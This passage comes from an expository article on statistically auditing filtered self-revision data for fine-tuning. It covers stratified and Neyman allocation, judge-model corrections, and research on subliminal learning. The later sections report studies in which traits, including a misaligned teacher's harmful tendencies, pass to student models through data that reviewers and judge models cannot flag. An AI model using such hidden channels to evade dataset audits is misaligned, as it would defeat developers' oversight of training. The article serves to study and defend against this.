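By the zero-failure formula, the reviewers need 29 random reviews inside the risky stratum to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad risky revision. If they sample the whole pool instead, they need 598, because the bad risky revisions make up only 0.5% of it. At two minutes a revision, reviewing the stratum sample takes about one hour and reviewing the whole-pool sample takes about twenty.

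The saving is this large only because so many revisions in the category are bad. If reviewers read 29 risky revisions and find nothing wrong, they have ruled out a problem rate of 10%. To rule out 1%, they would have to read 290.

### Weighting the results

To estimate the rate for the whole pool, auditors multiply each stratum's observed rate by the stratum's share of the pool and add the results:

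estimated rate = *W*₁*r*₁ + *W*₂*r*₂ + …

Here *W*₁ is the first stratum's share of the pool and *r*₁ is the share of bad revisions among those reviewed in that stratum. Each *r* is correct on average for its own stratum, so the weighted sum is correct on average for the pool, no matter how the auditors divided the reviews among the strata.

Suppose they read 500 revisions from each stratum and find 50 bad ones in the risky stratum and three in the ordinary one. The estimated rate for the whole pool is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.6%, or about 1.1%. An auditor who forgets the weights will report 53 bad revisions in 1,000, or 5.3%, about five times the weighted estimate. A larger sample with the same split doesn't fix this, because risky revisions make up half of the sample but only 5% of the pool.

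A published audit contains the same mistake on a small scale. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 959 multiple-choice questions that test whether misleading passages lead models to wrong answers. Six annotators audited a stratified sample of 150 questions, two per question. The table adds the upper confidence bound for each stratum, without the correction for small pools.

| Stratum | Questions | Reviewed | Faulty | Upper bound |
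|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wages, different dates | 200 | 15 | 0 | 18% |
| Minimum wages, different states | 200 | 15 | 0 | 18% |
| General questions, different times | 183 | 35 | 0 | 8% |
| General questions, different places | 184 | 35 | 0 | 8% |
| People and places that share a name | 192 | 50 | 1 | 9% |

Wang and colleagues reported one confirmed fault in 150, or 0.67%. The fault was in the stratum they had sampled most heavily, so the weighted estimate is lower, at 0.40%. The difference is harmless here, but if the fault had turned up among the minimum-wage questions, the weighted estimate would have been 1.4% and the raw figure would still have been 0.67%.

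Reviewing few minimum-wage questions was reasonable because fixed templates generated them from government records, and the two models that screened the candidates flagged none of the 400, compared with 168 of the 400 general questions. But finding no problems in 15 reviews can't rule out a problem rate of 17% in either minimum-wage stratum. Even with the two strata combined, for 30 reviews, the upper bound is about 10%.

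The reviewers' verdicts support conclusions about unread items only because the items read in each stratum were chosen at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what the verdicts show on their own from what the sampling design adds. If people read 1,000 of 100,000 revisions and find ten bad ones, the verdicts alone show only that the pool contains between 10 and 99,010 bad revisions.

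### Dividing the reviews between strata

The simplest way to divide reviews is proportional allocation, which gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the pool. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used AI labels to find legally regulated variables in 19,405 papers. A reviewer who could not see those labels checked 1,000 papers, drawn to match the mix of sources in the full set. The researchers then corrected one of their automatic counts by multiplying it by 0.415. A single multiplier is a rough correction because a labelling system rarely makes errors at the same rate everywhere.

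Proportional allocation does little for rare faults. To see why, count each verdict as 1 for a bad revision and 0 for a good one. In a stratum where a share *p* is bad, the standard deviation of the verdicts is

*s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

This is 0.30 in the risky stratum and 0.072 in the ordinary one. If the auditors read *n*₁ revisions from the first stratum and *n*₂ from the second, the variance of the weighted estimate (its average squared error over repeated audits) is

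*W*₁²*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *W*₂²*s*₂²/*n*₂,

leaving out the correction for small pools. One more review in the first stratum lowers the variance by about *W*₁²*s*₁²/*n*₁², and one more in the second lowers it by about *W*₂²*s*₂²/*n*₂². As long as one of these reductions is larger, the auditors gain by moving a review to that stratum. They can gain no more when the reductions are equal, and taking square roots gives

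*W*₁*s*₁/*n*₁ = *W*₂*s*₂/*n*₂.

So the number of reviews in each stratum should be proportional to its share of the pool times the standard deviation of its verdicts. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In the example, the product is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 for the risky stratum and 0.95 × 0.072 = 0.069 for the ordinary one. The risky 5% of the pool gets about 18% of the reviews, or 179 out of 1,000.

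The table compares this with other divisions. The second column shows the variance relative to a simple random sample of the same size, and the third shows the average result if the auditor forgets to apply the weights.

| Share of reviews in the risky stratum | Relative variance | Average estimate without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (proportional) | 0.96 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 1.5% |
| 18% (Neyman) | 0.71 | 2.2% |
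| 30% | 0.76 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2.41 | 8.1% |

Compared with a simple random sample, proportional allocation lowers the variance by about 4% and Neyman allocation by about 29%, so 1,000 reviews divided by Neyman's rule are as precise as about 1,400 random ones. An even split is no better than a simple random sample. Putting 80% of the reviews in the risky stratum more than doubles the variance, because only 200 reviews are left for the other 95% of the pool. Giving the risky stratum any share of the reviews between 10% and 30% achieves most of the gain, so auditors don't need to find the exact optimum.

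The gain is harder to get in an upper confidence bound. Suppose reviewers find 18 bad revisions among 179 risky ones and four among 821 ordinary ones. The textbook formula adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate and gives an upper bound of 1.4%, but it is unreliable when a stratum has only four bad revisions. A safer method computes an exact bound for each stratum at 97.5% confidence and weights the two bounds, which gives 0.05 × 15.4% + 0.95 × 1.24%, or about 2.0%. This is looser than the exact bound of 1.7% for a simple random sample of 1,000 with ten bad revisions, because the stratified method allows for both strata being at their upper limits at once.

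Neyman's rule also depends on standard deviations that the auditors don't know before the audit. They can use values from earlier audits or estimate them from a pilot, a small first sample. Pilots work badly for rare faults. A pilot of 50 reviews in the ordinary stratum has a 77% chance of finding nothing bad, and the estimated standard deviation is then zero. Taken literally, the rule would then give no further reviews to that stratum, which is 95% of the pool.

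Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied the problem in experiments that compare a treatment group with a control group. They found that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an even split when the groups vary about equally, or when outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme values account for much of the variation. Verdicts on a rare fault are heavy-tailed in this sense. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) traces the loss of precision to pilots that make one group look far less variable than it is. A minimum number of reviews for every stratum prevents the worst results.

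### Detection, estimation and severity

Neyman allocation is the best way to divide reviews among strata for estimating the rate of the whole pool. The best division is different for other purposes, as the table shows for the same two strata.

| Purpose | Reviews in proportion to | Share in the risky stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the rate of the whole pool | Size × standard deviation | 18% |
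| Rule out a rate of 1% in each stratum | Nearly equal numbers | 49% |
| Estimate total harm, if a bad risky revision counts as ten ordinary ones | Size × standard deviation × harm | 69% |
| Measure the difference between the two rates | Standard deviation | 81% |

The number of reviews needed for detection hardly depends on the size of the stratum. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean reviews in either stratum, although the ordinary one is 19 times larger than the risky one. Size matters much more when estimating the rate of the whole pool, because an error of one percentage point in the ordinary stratum moves the estimate 19 times as far as the same error in the risky one.

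Some researchers use separate samples to estimate error rates and to examine failures. *ARCHER* (2026), on training small models to reason with tools, used a plain random sample of test problems to estimate how often each error occurs. To inspect particular failures, it used a second sample, stratified by whether the answer was correct, whether the problem needed a tool and how long the reasoning was. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) focuses more on finding failures. It ranks prompts that have passed a brief test by how likely they are to have an undetected failure, then runs the remaining tests on the highest-ranked ones. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the failure rate among those prompts is not an estimate of the rate among all prompts.

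Auditors can account for severity in two ways. They can count each bad risky revision as, say, ten bad ordinary ones and estimate the total harm. The choice of ten is a judgement about consequences that sampling can't settle, and it raises the best share of reviews for the risky stratum from 18% to 69%. Or they can set a stricter limit on the rate of bad revisions in the risky stratum. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% among its 5,000 revisions takes 2,253 reviews that find nothing bad, or 45% of the stratum. Reading all 5,000 would take about 170 hours instead of 75, and it would find the bad revisions as well as count them.

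Setting a separate pass-or-fail rule for every stratum makes it more likely that at least one will fail, even when few revisions are bad. Suppose auditors form ten large strata and require 299 clean reviews in each. If only 0.1% of revisions in every stratum are bad, each stratum has a 26% chance of failing, and there is a 95% chance that at least one of the ten fails. Developers who want a rule for each stratum should define few strata and allow some bad revisions in each sample.

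### Choosing the strata

Before anyone reviews the sample, auditors need to define the strata and label every accepted revision with its stratum. They need the labels to count the revisions in each stratum and sample from it at random. If the strata were defined after review, someone could draw a boundary around the bad revisions and produce a category with a high rate of them. A pattern noticed during review is a good reason to define a new stratum, but the rate for that stratum has to come from a fresh sample.

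Topic is the most obvious way to divide the pool. A model usually assigns the labels and, as in *Statutory AI*, gets some of them wrong. Wrong labels make the audit less efficient, but they don't bias the estimate. Suppose the topic classifier finds only 4,000 of the 5,000 risky revisions, and the 1,000 it misses include 100 bad ones. Those 1,000 then fall into the ordinary stratum, which now has 96,000 revisions, 0.63% of them bad. Reviewers who sample both strata at random and weight the results by the strata's new sizes will still estimate an overall bad rate of 1% on average.

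Strata based on severity raise a different difficulty, because nobody knows how severe a fault is before the review finds it. Auditors have to estimate severity from the prompt. A question about drug doses, for example, is much more likely to lead to a dangerous error than a request for a birthday poem. These estimates are imperfect, so reviewers will find severe faults in harmless-looking categories only if they read those categories too.

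An auditor can also define strata by the filter's score. The filter came closest to rejecting the revisions just above the threshold, so if its scores are informative, a larger share of those revisions will be bad. If all scores are whole numbers, the thresholds in *Constitutional adapters* leave only six combinations of alignment and realism scores, and an auditor could use those as strata.

High automatic scores can be wrong. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, examined 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, with an automatic score for how well the evidence supports each answer. For one system, the top tenth of answers scored close to the maximum, but people judged that the evidence did not support 23% of them.

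Disagreement between two filters is another useful sign of risk. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract experiments from papers on recycling PET plastic. A judge model then compared each record with its paper. They tested the judge on 296 records from 24 papers for which people had already compiled the correct data. A simple matching program also graded these records against the compiled data, and people then reviewed 112 of them.

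| Automatic verdicts | Records | Reviewed by people | Judge model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 233 | 49, drawn at random | 49 |
| Graders disagreed | 51 | 51 | 43 |
| Both flagged an error | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 296 | 112 | 96 |

They reported that people agreed with the judge on 96 of the 112 reviewed records, or 85.7%. That figure is unweighted. The 49 records that both graders accepted represent 233, so the weighted agreement is about 94.6%. When both graders found an error, their agreement was unreliable, since people disagreed with the judge on eight of those 12 records.

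The number of strata matters as well as how they are defined. Ten topics, three levels of severity and four score bands make 120 strata, so 1,000 reviews would put about eight in each. Liu and colleagues found that even ten score bands can be too many when there are few labels. With 100 labels on a dataset that already had four task groups, ten bands per group left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each, and five bands per group gave a more accurate estimate.

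### Keeping a random share everywhere

All of these strata depend on someone's idea of where faults occur. Suppose the 500 bad ordinary revisions in the example all come from 1,000 revisions in a language that nobody on the team reads, and nobody has thought of language as a risk. An audit confined to risky topics would measure the 10% rate in those topics precisely and find none of the 500. If the auditors also assumed the rest of the pool was clean, they would estimate the overall rate at 0.5%, half its true value.

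Random reviews in the ordinary stratum protect against this. With 1,000 reviews, Neyman allocation puts 821 there, which gives about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 500. With 100 ordinary reviews, the chance drops to 41%. The auditors can choose the number of ordinary reviews based on the rate they want to rule out in the rest of the pool. To rule out 1%, they need the usual 299 clean reviews.

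This is the best reply to bin Javaid and colleagues' advice that people review only the records on which automatic graders disagree. Their evidence for ignoring the rest was a random sample of 49 jointly accepted records, all of which were correct. By the zero-failure formula, the upper bound on the error rate among such records is about 6%. If they had followed their own advice from the start, they would have had no evidence about 233 of the 296 records.

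Their result may also not carry over to other data. All the test records concerned one recycling process, while the full dataset of 3,942 records includes others. The matching program needs data that people have already compiled, so most of the full dataset had no second grade to compare with the judge's. Two graders can also make the same mistakes, and reviewers who read only disagreements will never see them.

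*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ranking models with a mixture of human and automatic judgements. Human sampling could fall to zero without making the statistics unreliable if the judge model were perfect, but with a realistic judge, people need to keep sampling. The paper describes a common compromise in which a simple rule chooses most comparisons and the rest are chosen uniformly at random. The random share can be smaller when the judge is better.

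### Estimating with automatic scores

Automatic scores can do more than define strata. In prediction-powered inference, auditors use a judge model's verdicts on the whole pool and correct them with a sample that people have reviewed. The estimate is

average judge verdict over the pool + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) over the sample.

Suppose a second judge model flags 1.5% of the accepted pool as bad. People review 1,000 random revisions and find 11 bad ones, where the judge had flagged 16. The judge's verdicts are too high by 0.5 percentage points on the sample, so the estimate is 1.5% − 0.5%, or 1.0%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the judge is poor. If the judge is good, the differences are mostly zero and vary little, and the estimate is more precise than one from the 1,000 human verdicts alone. (Another approach corrects the judge by its measured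 rates of missed and false flags, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).)

The auditors need the filter's scores or a different judge. The filter accepted every revision in the accepted pool, so its verdicts are all "good" and the formula would just return the human estimate.

When bad revisions are rare, the judge's false alarms matter most. Suppose 1% of the revisions in the pool are bad and the judge catches 60% of them. The table shows the variance relative to using only human verdicts, first with the judge's verdicts at full weight and then at the best possible weight.

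| Good revisions that the judge flags | Judge counted in full | Judge with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 0.94 |

A judge that wrongly flags 5% of good revisions produces about eight false alarms for every bad revision it catches. Giving its verdicts full weight makes the estimate five times as variable, and even the best weight saves only 6%. In practice, auditors have to estimate the best weight from the same sample, which makes the result somewhat less precise.

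Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, applied the correction separately within each stratum. A judge may be too lenient on one kind of question and too strict on another, and a single correction has to cover both biases. In their simulation with two strata where the judge had different biases, the unstratified method was barely better than human labels alone, while the stratified method was much better. When the judge behaved the same way in both strata, stratifying made no difference.

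They also tested the method on real data, with ten strata based on the judge's scores. On a dataset of machine-written summaries, which people rated for whether the source document supported them, 300 human ratings gave about as narrow a confidence interval as 600 would without the judge. The method also did better on question answering and on classifying galaxies. But the guarantee behind the intervals is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit as the sample grows. Fisch and colleagues advised considering other methods when the results for a particular finite sample matter most, as they do in an audit where three bad revisions are expected.

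Part of their gain came from reviewing more examples from strata where they expected human verdicts to vary, based on the judge's confidence. This is Neyman allocation with the judge's confidence in place of the unknown standard deviations. Liu and colleagues tested how much each of these steps adds.

Liu and colleagues took four datasets in which people had already judged every item, hid the human verdicts, and revealed only those for the items each method selected. In three of the datasets, people had chosen between pairs of answers. The fourth contained 1,000 answers from each of the 19 systems that cite evidence. Every method used the automatic scores for all items and, in the main comparison, the human verdicts for a quarter of them. Because Liu and colleagues had all the verdicts, they could calculate each estimate's exact error.

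Dividing the items into ten strata by score helped a lot by itself. On the pairs of answers, a sample without score strata had 7% to 62% more squared error than a proportional sample with them, and almost three times as much for one of the 19 systems. The gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the items, so it came from the information in the scores.

With ten score strata, correcting the estimate afterwards with the scores added little. Even the best possible linear correction, calculated from the hidden verdicts, reduced the squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. Without score strata, similar corrections reduced it by up to 38%. The strata already use most of the information a correction would use, so an auditor who stratifies by score can usually skip the correction.

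Unequal allocation had larger effects in both directions. When Liu and colleagues used the judge's confidence to choose the allocation, the error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, by almost half in the best case. In the worst case, the error rose by 71.7% for the system with nearly perfect scores in its top stratum. The scores implied that human verdicts there would hardly vary, so the rule cut the number of reviews from 25 to five, but people rejected 23% of the answers in that stratum. Artificially raising the judge's confidence increased the error in 26 of 27 comparisons, and lowering it reduced the error in 20.

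A pilot can reveal such strata, but combining its verdicts with later ones biases the estimate towards the results of pilots that found too little variation. If a pilot happens to find no variation in a stratum that does vary, the stratum gets few further reviews, and the misleading pilot verdicts dominate its average. If the pilot happens to find a lot of variation, the stratum gets many further reviews, which dilute the pilot's verdicts.

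Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging two allocations, one learned from a pilot and one based only on the automatic scores. The averaged allocation had lower error than the score-only allocation for 17 of the 19 systems. But its standard 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 88.09% to 93.54% of repetitions, depending on the system. With the pilot-based allocation alone, coverage fell as low as 75%. An audit needs a reliable upper bound, so a more accurate estimate can be less useful if its interval contains the true value less often than claimed.

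Active sampling goes further by giving each revision its own probability of selection, based on how uncertain the judge is about it. The auditors divide each verdict by that probability, so a bad revision drawn with a probability of 20% counts as five, and one drawn with a probability of 0.5% counts as 200. In a pool of 100,000, one bad revision drawn at 0.5% raises the estimated share of bad revisions by 0.2 percentage points.

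*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that the ideal sampler would draw only defective items, but that this requires knowing which ones they are. The paper therefore combines active sampling with strata, which limit the damage from bad scores. Liu and colleagues found that one active method beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems but beat the simple stratified sample for only four. The active method also used more reviews than planned in about 48% of runs, a problem for a team with a fixed budget.

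Randomly selecting items for human audit keeps such methods valid when the judges fail, though poor judges make the bounds less precise. In a test in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), the bounds still held when every judge model was wrong in the same way on about 8% of the items. For safety assessments, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) keeps expert ratings as the standard for checking the judges.

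For an accepted pool, two or three strata with extra reviews in the riskiest one are a better starting point than the design Liu and colleagues recommend for teams without earlier human labels. Their design uses proportional sampling in five to ten score strata and a weighted average of the human verdicts. They tested it on outcomes that were not rare, such as which of two answers people prefer. If 1% of the revisions in a pool are bad, a sample of 250 contains two or three bad ones, so most of ten strata would contain none, and standard intervals would probably do worse than they did in those tests. Proportional sampling also saves little when faults are rare, as the 4% in the two-stratum example shows.

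## The third view: reading examples cannot show that a dataset is safe

On the third view, reviewers can find bad revisions in an accepted pool but can't show that the pool is safe to train on, because some faults appear only in the pool as a whole. A reviewer judges one revision at a time, but fine-tuning adjusts the model to patterns across all of them, including how often each kind of answer occurs. Training on a pool can therefore teach a model something harmful even if a careful reader would accept every revision in it, and in that case reading more revisions doesn't help.

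Some of these faults are ordinary. Referring a user to a doctor may be sensible, but a model fine-tuned on thousands of referrals may stop answering simple questions about cold medicine. A reassuring tone suits a worried user but becomes flattery when every answer has it. The label that opened a third of Lowet and Kurzeja's system prompts was the same kind of fault.

Defenders of item-by-item review could argue for stricter standards, which would catch many evasions. If the referral to a doctor was unnecessary, for example, reviewers should count the revision as bad. But stricter standards don't help when two answers are equally good and the problem is how often the model gives each one.

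### A pool in which every revision passes

Suppose a pipeline includes 8,000 prompts in which an employee describes a dispute with a manager and asks whether to complain formally or settle it informally. All the disputes are close cases, so a careful reviewer would accept either piece of advice. The model's first answers split evenly between the two. The critique step applies a principle about avoiding needless conflict, which moves some revisions towards settling. The filter then accepts 95% of the revisions that advise settling and 70% of those that advise complaining.

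| Stage | Advise settling | Advise complaining | Share that advise settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 4,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| Revisions | 5,600 | 2,400 | 70% |
| Accepted revisions | 5,320 | 1,680 | 76% |

The bad-acceptance rate is zero, so reviewers who read all 7,000 accepted revisions without making a mistake would pass the pool. They would also pass a pool with 3,500 revisions of each kind, so counting bad revisions can't distinguish the two pools. But a model fine-tuned on the accepted pool will probably steer most employees in close cases away from complaining.

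Comparing frequencies reveals the shift. If people label the advice in 300 random accepted revisions and 300 random first answers, they can expect about 228 of the revisions and 150 of the first answers to advise settling. The difference is 26 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven. Finding out how much of the shift came from the filter takes more labels, about 850 from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 70% to 76%. The first answers should come from the prompts whose revisions survived, because the filter may remove some kinds of prompt more often than others.

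For ordinary faults, then, the random sample that reviewers already read may contain the evidence, which is lost when reviewers record only a pass or fail. They could also record the advice or tone of each answer, but it is hard to know what to record. A program can compare how often each phrase appears in two sets of answers, but if it tests 1,000 phrases at the 5% level and none of them really differ in frequency, about 50 will appear to differ by chance.

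A real difference isn't necessarily a fault either, because revision is supposed to change the answers. Someone has to decide what the frequencies should be, because the first answers are only a baseline. If the model had already favoured settling in 76% of them, comparing them with the accepted revisions would show no change.

### Subliminal learning

The strongest evidence for the third view comes from data in which readers wouldn't know what to count. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, and their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. They gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt that made it love owls, for example. They then asked it to continue short lists of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the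 student, on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about owls.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press summary of the paper, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, did so 12% of the time. The control matters because fine-tuning on lists of numbers might by itself change which animals a model names. The two students' training differed only in the teacher's preference.

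The researchers found the same effect when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. They also used a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but Nature Asia reports that the student still produced harmful answers. The animal preferences are a convenient test case, but this last result makes the effect a safety problem.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that other models couldn't identify the trait in the data, whether they judged the data or were given it as examples in their prompts. A human reviewer would presumably have passed all of these lists, and rightly, since each is a plausible list of numbers.

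Subliminal learning differs from model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse over several generations. As *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes, a student can acquire a trait without any loss of performance, so test scores may not reveal the trait.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues saw the effect mainly when the teacher and the student were the same model. A model's initialisation is the starting values of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers proved that if a teacher and a student share an initialisation, one small training step on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about.

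Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a first-order version of the mathematics. Let *Δ* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *JΔ*, where *J* is a table showing how much each output changes with each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step points in the direction *J*ᵀ*JΔ*. The overlap of that step with the teacher's own change is

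*Δ*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*JΔ* = |*JΔ*|² ≥ 0.

The step has a component towards the teacher unless the two models already agree on that input. The subject of the input doesn't appear in the calculation. But the same *J* has to describe both models, and models with different initialisations have different *J*s. The result also gives only the step's direction, so it shows that a trait can transfer but not how strongly.

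The theorem concerns a teacher whose weights have changed. A teacher that has only received a system prompt has the same weights as the student, and researchers disagree about how the student then picks up the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect to one steering vector, a fixed addition to the model's internal activations that pushes its behaviour in one direction. On this account, the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and the student learns to reproduce that vector. Hadley and Gultepe found this pattern only when they had used a steering vector to give the teacher its trait. Students of prompted teachers acquired the trait just as well but didn't show the pattern.

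Self-revision may well meet the shared-initialisation condition, because the model that writes the revisions is often the model that developers then fine-tune, or a close relative. In Bai and colleagues' method, the helpful model that wrote the revisions and the pretrained model that learned from them shared a starting point if one was trained from the other. Pipelines that take their text from an unrelated model are less exposed, but not completely safe. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as prompts for self-revision often do.

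A student can only acquire what the reviser has and the student lacks. If both are the same model, that difference comes from the reviser's instructions, with the principles and the critique taking the place of the sentence about owls. Developers want some of the effects of those instructions but would worry about unintended ones. Training a model on its own revisions is more likely to preserve an unwanted trait it already has than to introduce a new one.

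### The nearest test to self-revision

Nobody appears to have published a test of subliminal learning on filtered self-revisions. The closest experiment, in Gisler, He and Qiu's *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), used paraphrases. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A judge model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less or contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For the control, they fine-tuned a student on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt, using the same judge to filter them.

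They repeated the test for dolphins and eagles with sentences that were hostile to the animal, such as a claim that dolphins are ugly. The table shows how many percentage points more often the student named the teacher's animal than the control student did.

| Teacher's animal | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
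| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

A second judge model re-scored a sample of the accepted paraphrases and rejected about 2% of the unrelated ones. This is equivalent to a bad-acceptance rate of about 2%, though judged by a model instead of human reviewers, and a pool like this would pass many audits. Gisler and colleagues inspected the doubtful cases and found no systematic change of meaning. They also looked for words that the dolphin-loving teacher used unusually often. It used "wave" five times and the neutral teacher used it once, but every use suited its sentence (one was about sound).

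The result is weaker evidence about self-revision than about paraphrase. Only two of the five animals transferred strongly, and the system prompt told the teacher to imbue its answers with its love for the animal. A reviser also has to change what an answer says, so its preferences have more chances to show. Gisler and colleagues didn't have people check the paraphrases for faithfulness and couldn't rule out slight differences in meaning. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers transferred similarly through paraphrases written by another model, Llama-3.1-8B.

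The filter might also transmit a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small student models wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model that preferred one animal scored each attempt. Training reinforced the best-scoring attempts in each group of eight. The students never read anything the judge wrote, so its preference could reach them only through the scores. Compared with students whose judge preferred a different animal, they shifted towards their own judge's animal in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge and type of text.

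A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, which rarely affected the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) studies a coarser signal, a judge's preferences between number sequences, with Qwen 2.5 7B as both judge and student. A filter that only keeps or discards revisions also sends a coarse signal. A developer worried about this route can take the simple precaution of using a judge from another family.

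### How much depends on the fine-tuning method

In 2026, several groups asked how robust the effect is. Much of the disagreement concerns LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves computing resources by freezing the model's original weights and training a small addition called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions the change to the weights can take. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights.

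In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. It also depended on context. They fine-tuned a Qwen model, with its default system prompt, on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. At rank 32, the model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt and in 12.9% when tested without it. They concluded that the effect is a fragile and unstable way to transmit behaviour.

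Researchers at Carnegie Mellon replied, first in a LessWrong post, *subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), and then in a longer paper, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026). They argued that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need a larger one. In the longer paper, which used a suitable rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, the preference transferred strongly under full fine-tuning and at every rank they tested.

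The additional lists had to be new. Higher-rank students moved less after 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists than after two passes over 25,800 lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can fit a small dataset by memorising it, but that adopting the teacher's preference becomes simpler when there are many different examples. Penalties that keep the student's weights close to their original values also strengthened the transfer, although developers might expect them to limit it.

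These results make it hard to call a dataset safe without saying how developers will use it, and Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of synthetic data consider the intended training. Pool size can matter, for example, but the zero-failure formula does not include it. In these experiments, full fine-tuning had almost no effect with 25,800 lists and a strong effect with 500,000. The same teacher wrote both sets, so an audit would presumably have given them the same result.

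A developer who repeats self-revision with each new model has a further reason for caution. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), student models became the teachers of later students, and when a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly over the generations.

### Finding and removing the signal

The third view is more worrying because developers can't readily find and delete the examples that carry a hidden trait. Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the effect to divergence tokens. A token is a short piece of text, such as a digit or part of a word, and a divergence token occurs where teachers with different traits would have continued differently. Excluding these tokens from training largely removes the effect, but to find them, researchers need to compare several teachers with different known traits.

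*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that doesn't need the extra teachers. Data attribution uses gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, to estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a given behaviour. The researchers ranked number lists, and the individual tokens in them, by their estimated contribution to naming the teacher's animal. They then trained new students on only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked parts.

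The results depended heavily on the model and the animal. For a Qwen model and a preference for dogs, the top 10% of tokens had the same effect as the whole dataset, and removing the highest-ranked lists sharply reduced the preference. The same method separated the data less well for elephants. On the OLMo model, no method of ranking whole lists gave a clear result, except for dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that the signal may be in a few tokens scattered over many lists. Averaging over a list would then dilute the signal, and there would often be no single bad example to delete.

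Attribution also requires knowing which behaviour to look for. The researchers scored the data for its influence on answers that name a particular animal, but a developer who suspects an unknown trait has no such answers to use. Hadley and Gultepe found that gradients on the data pointed towards the teacher's bias even without such answers, but only for teachers with steering vectors.

### Comparing the whole dataset with a baseline

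Whole datasets are easier to check in self-revision pipelines because the unrevised answers to the same prompts already exist. Developers can compare these first answers with the accepted revisions on length, tone, refusals and recommendations, as in the workplace disputes example. A judge model can label every answer in both sets, if people check a random sample of its labels.

The comparison misses any feature that nobody counts and any trait that the first answers already have. The features associated with a hidden trait may look meaningless. In Kim and Choi's experiments, a judge with a preference for an animal tended to favour invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, or favoured larger or smaller numbers. A program could detect these differences, but it's hard to see how anyone would have linked them to an animal beforehand.

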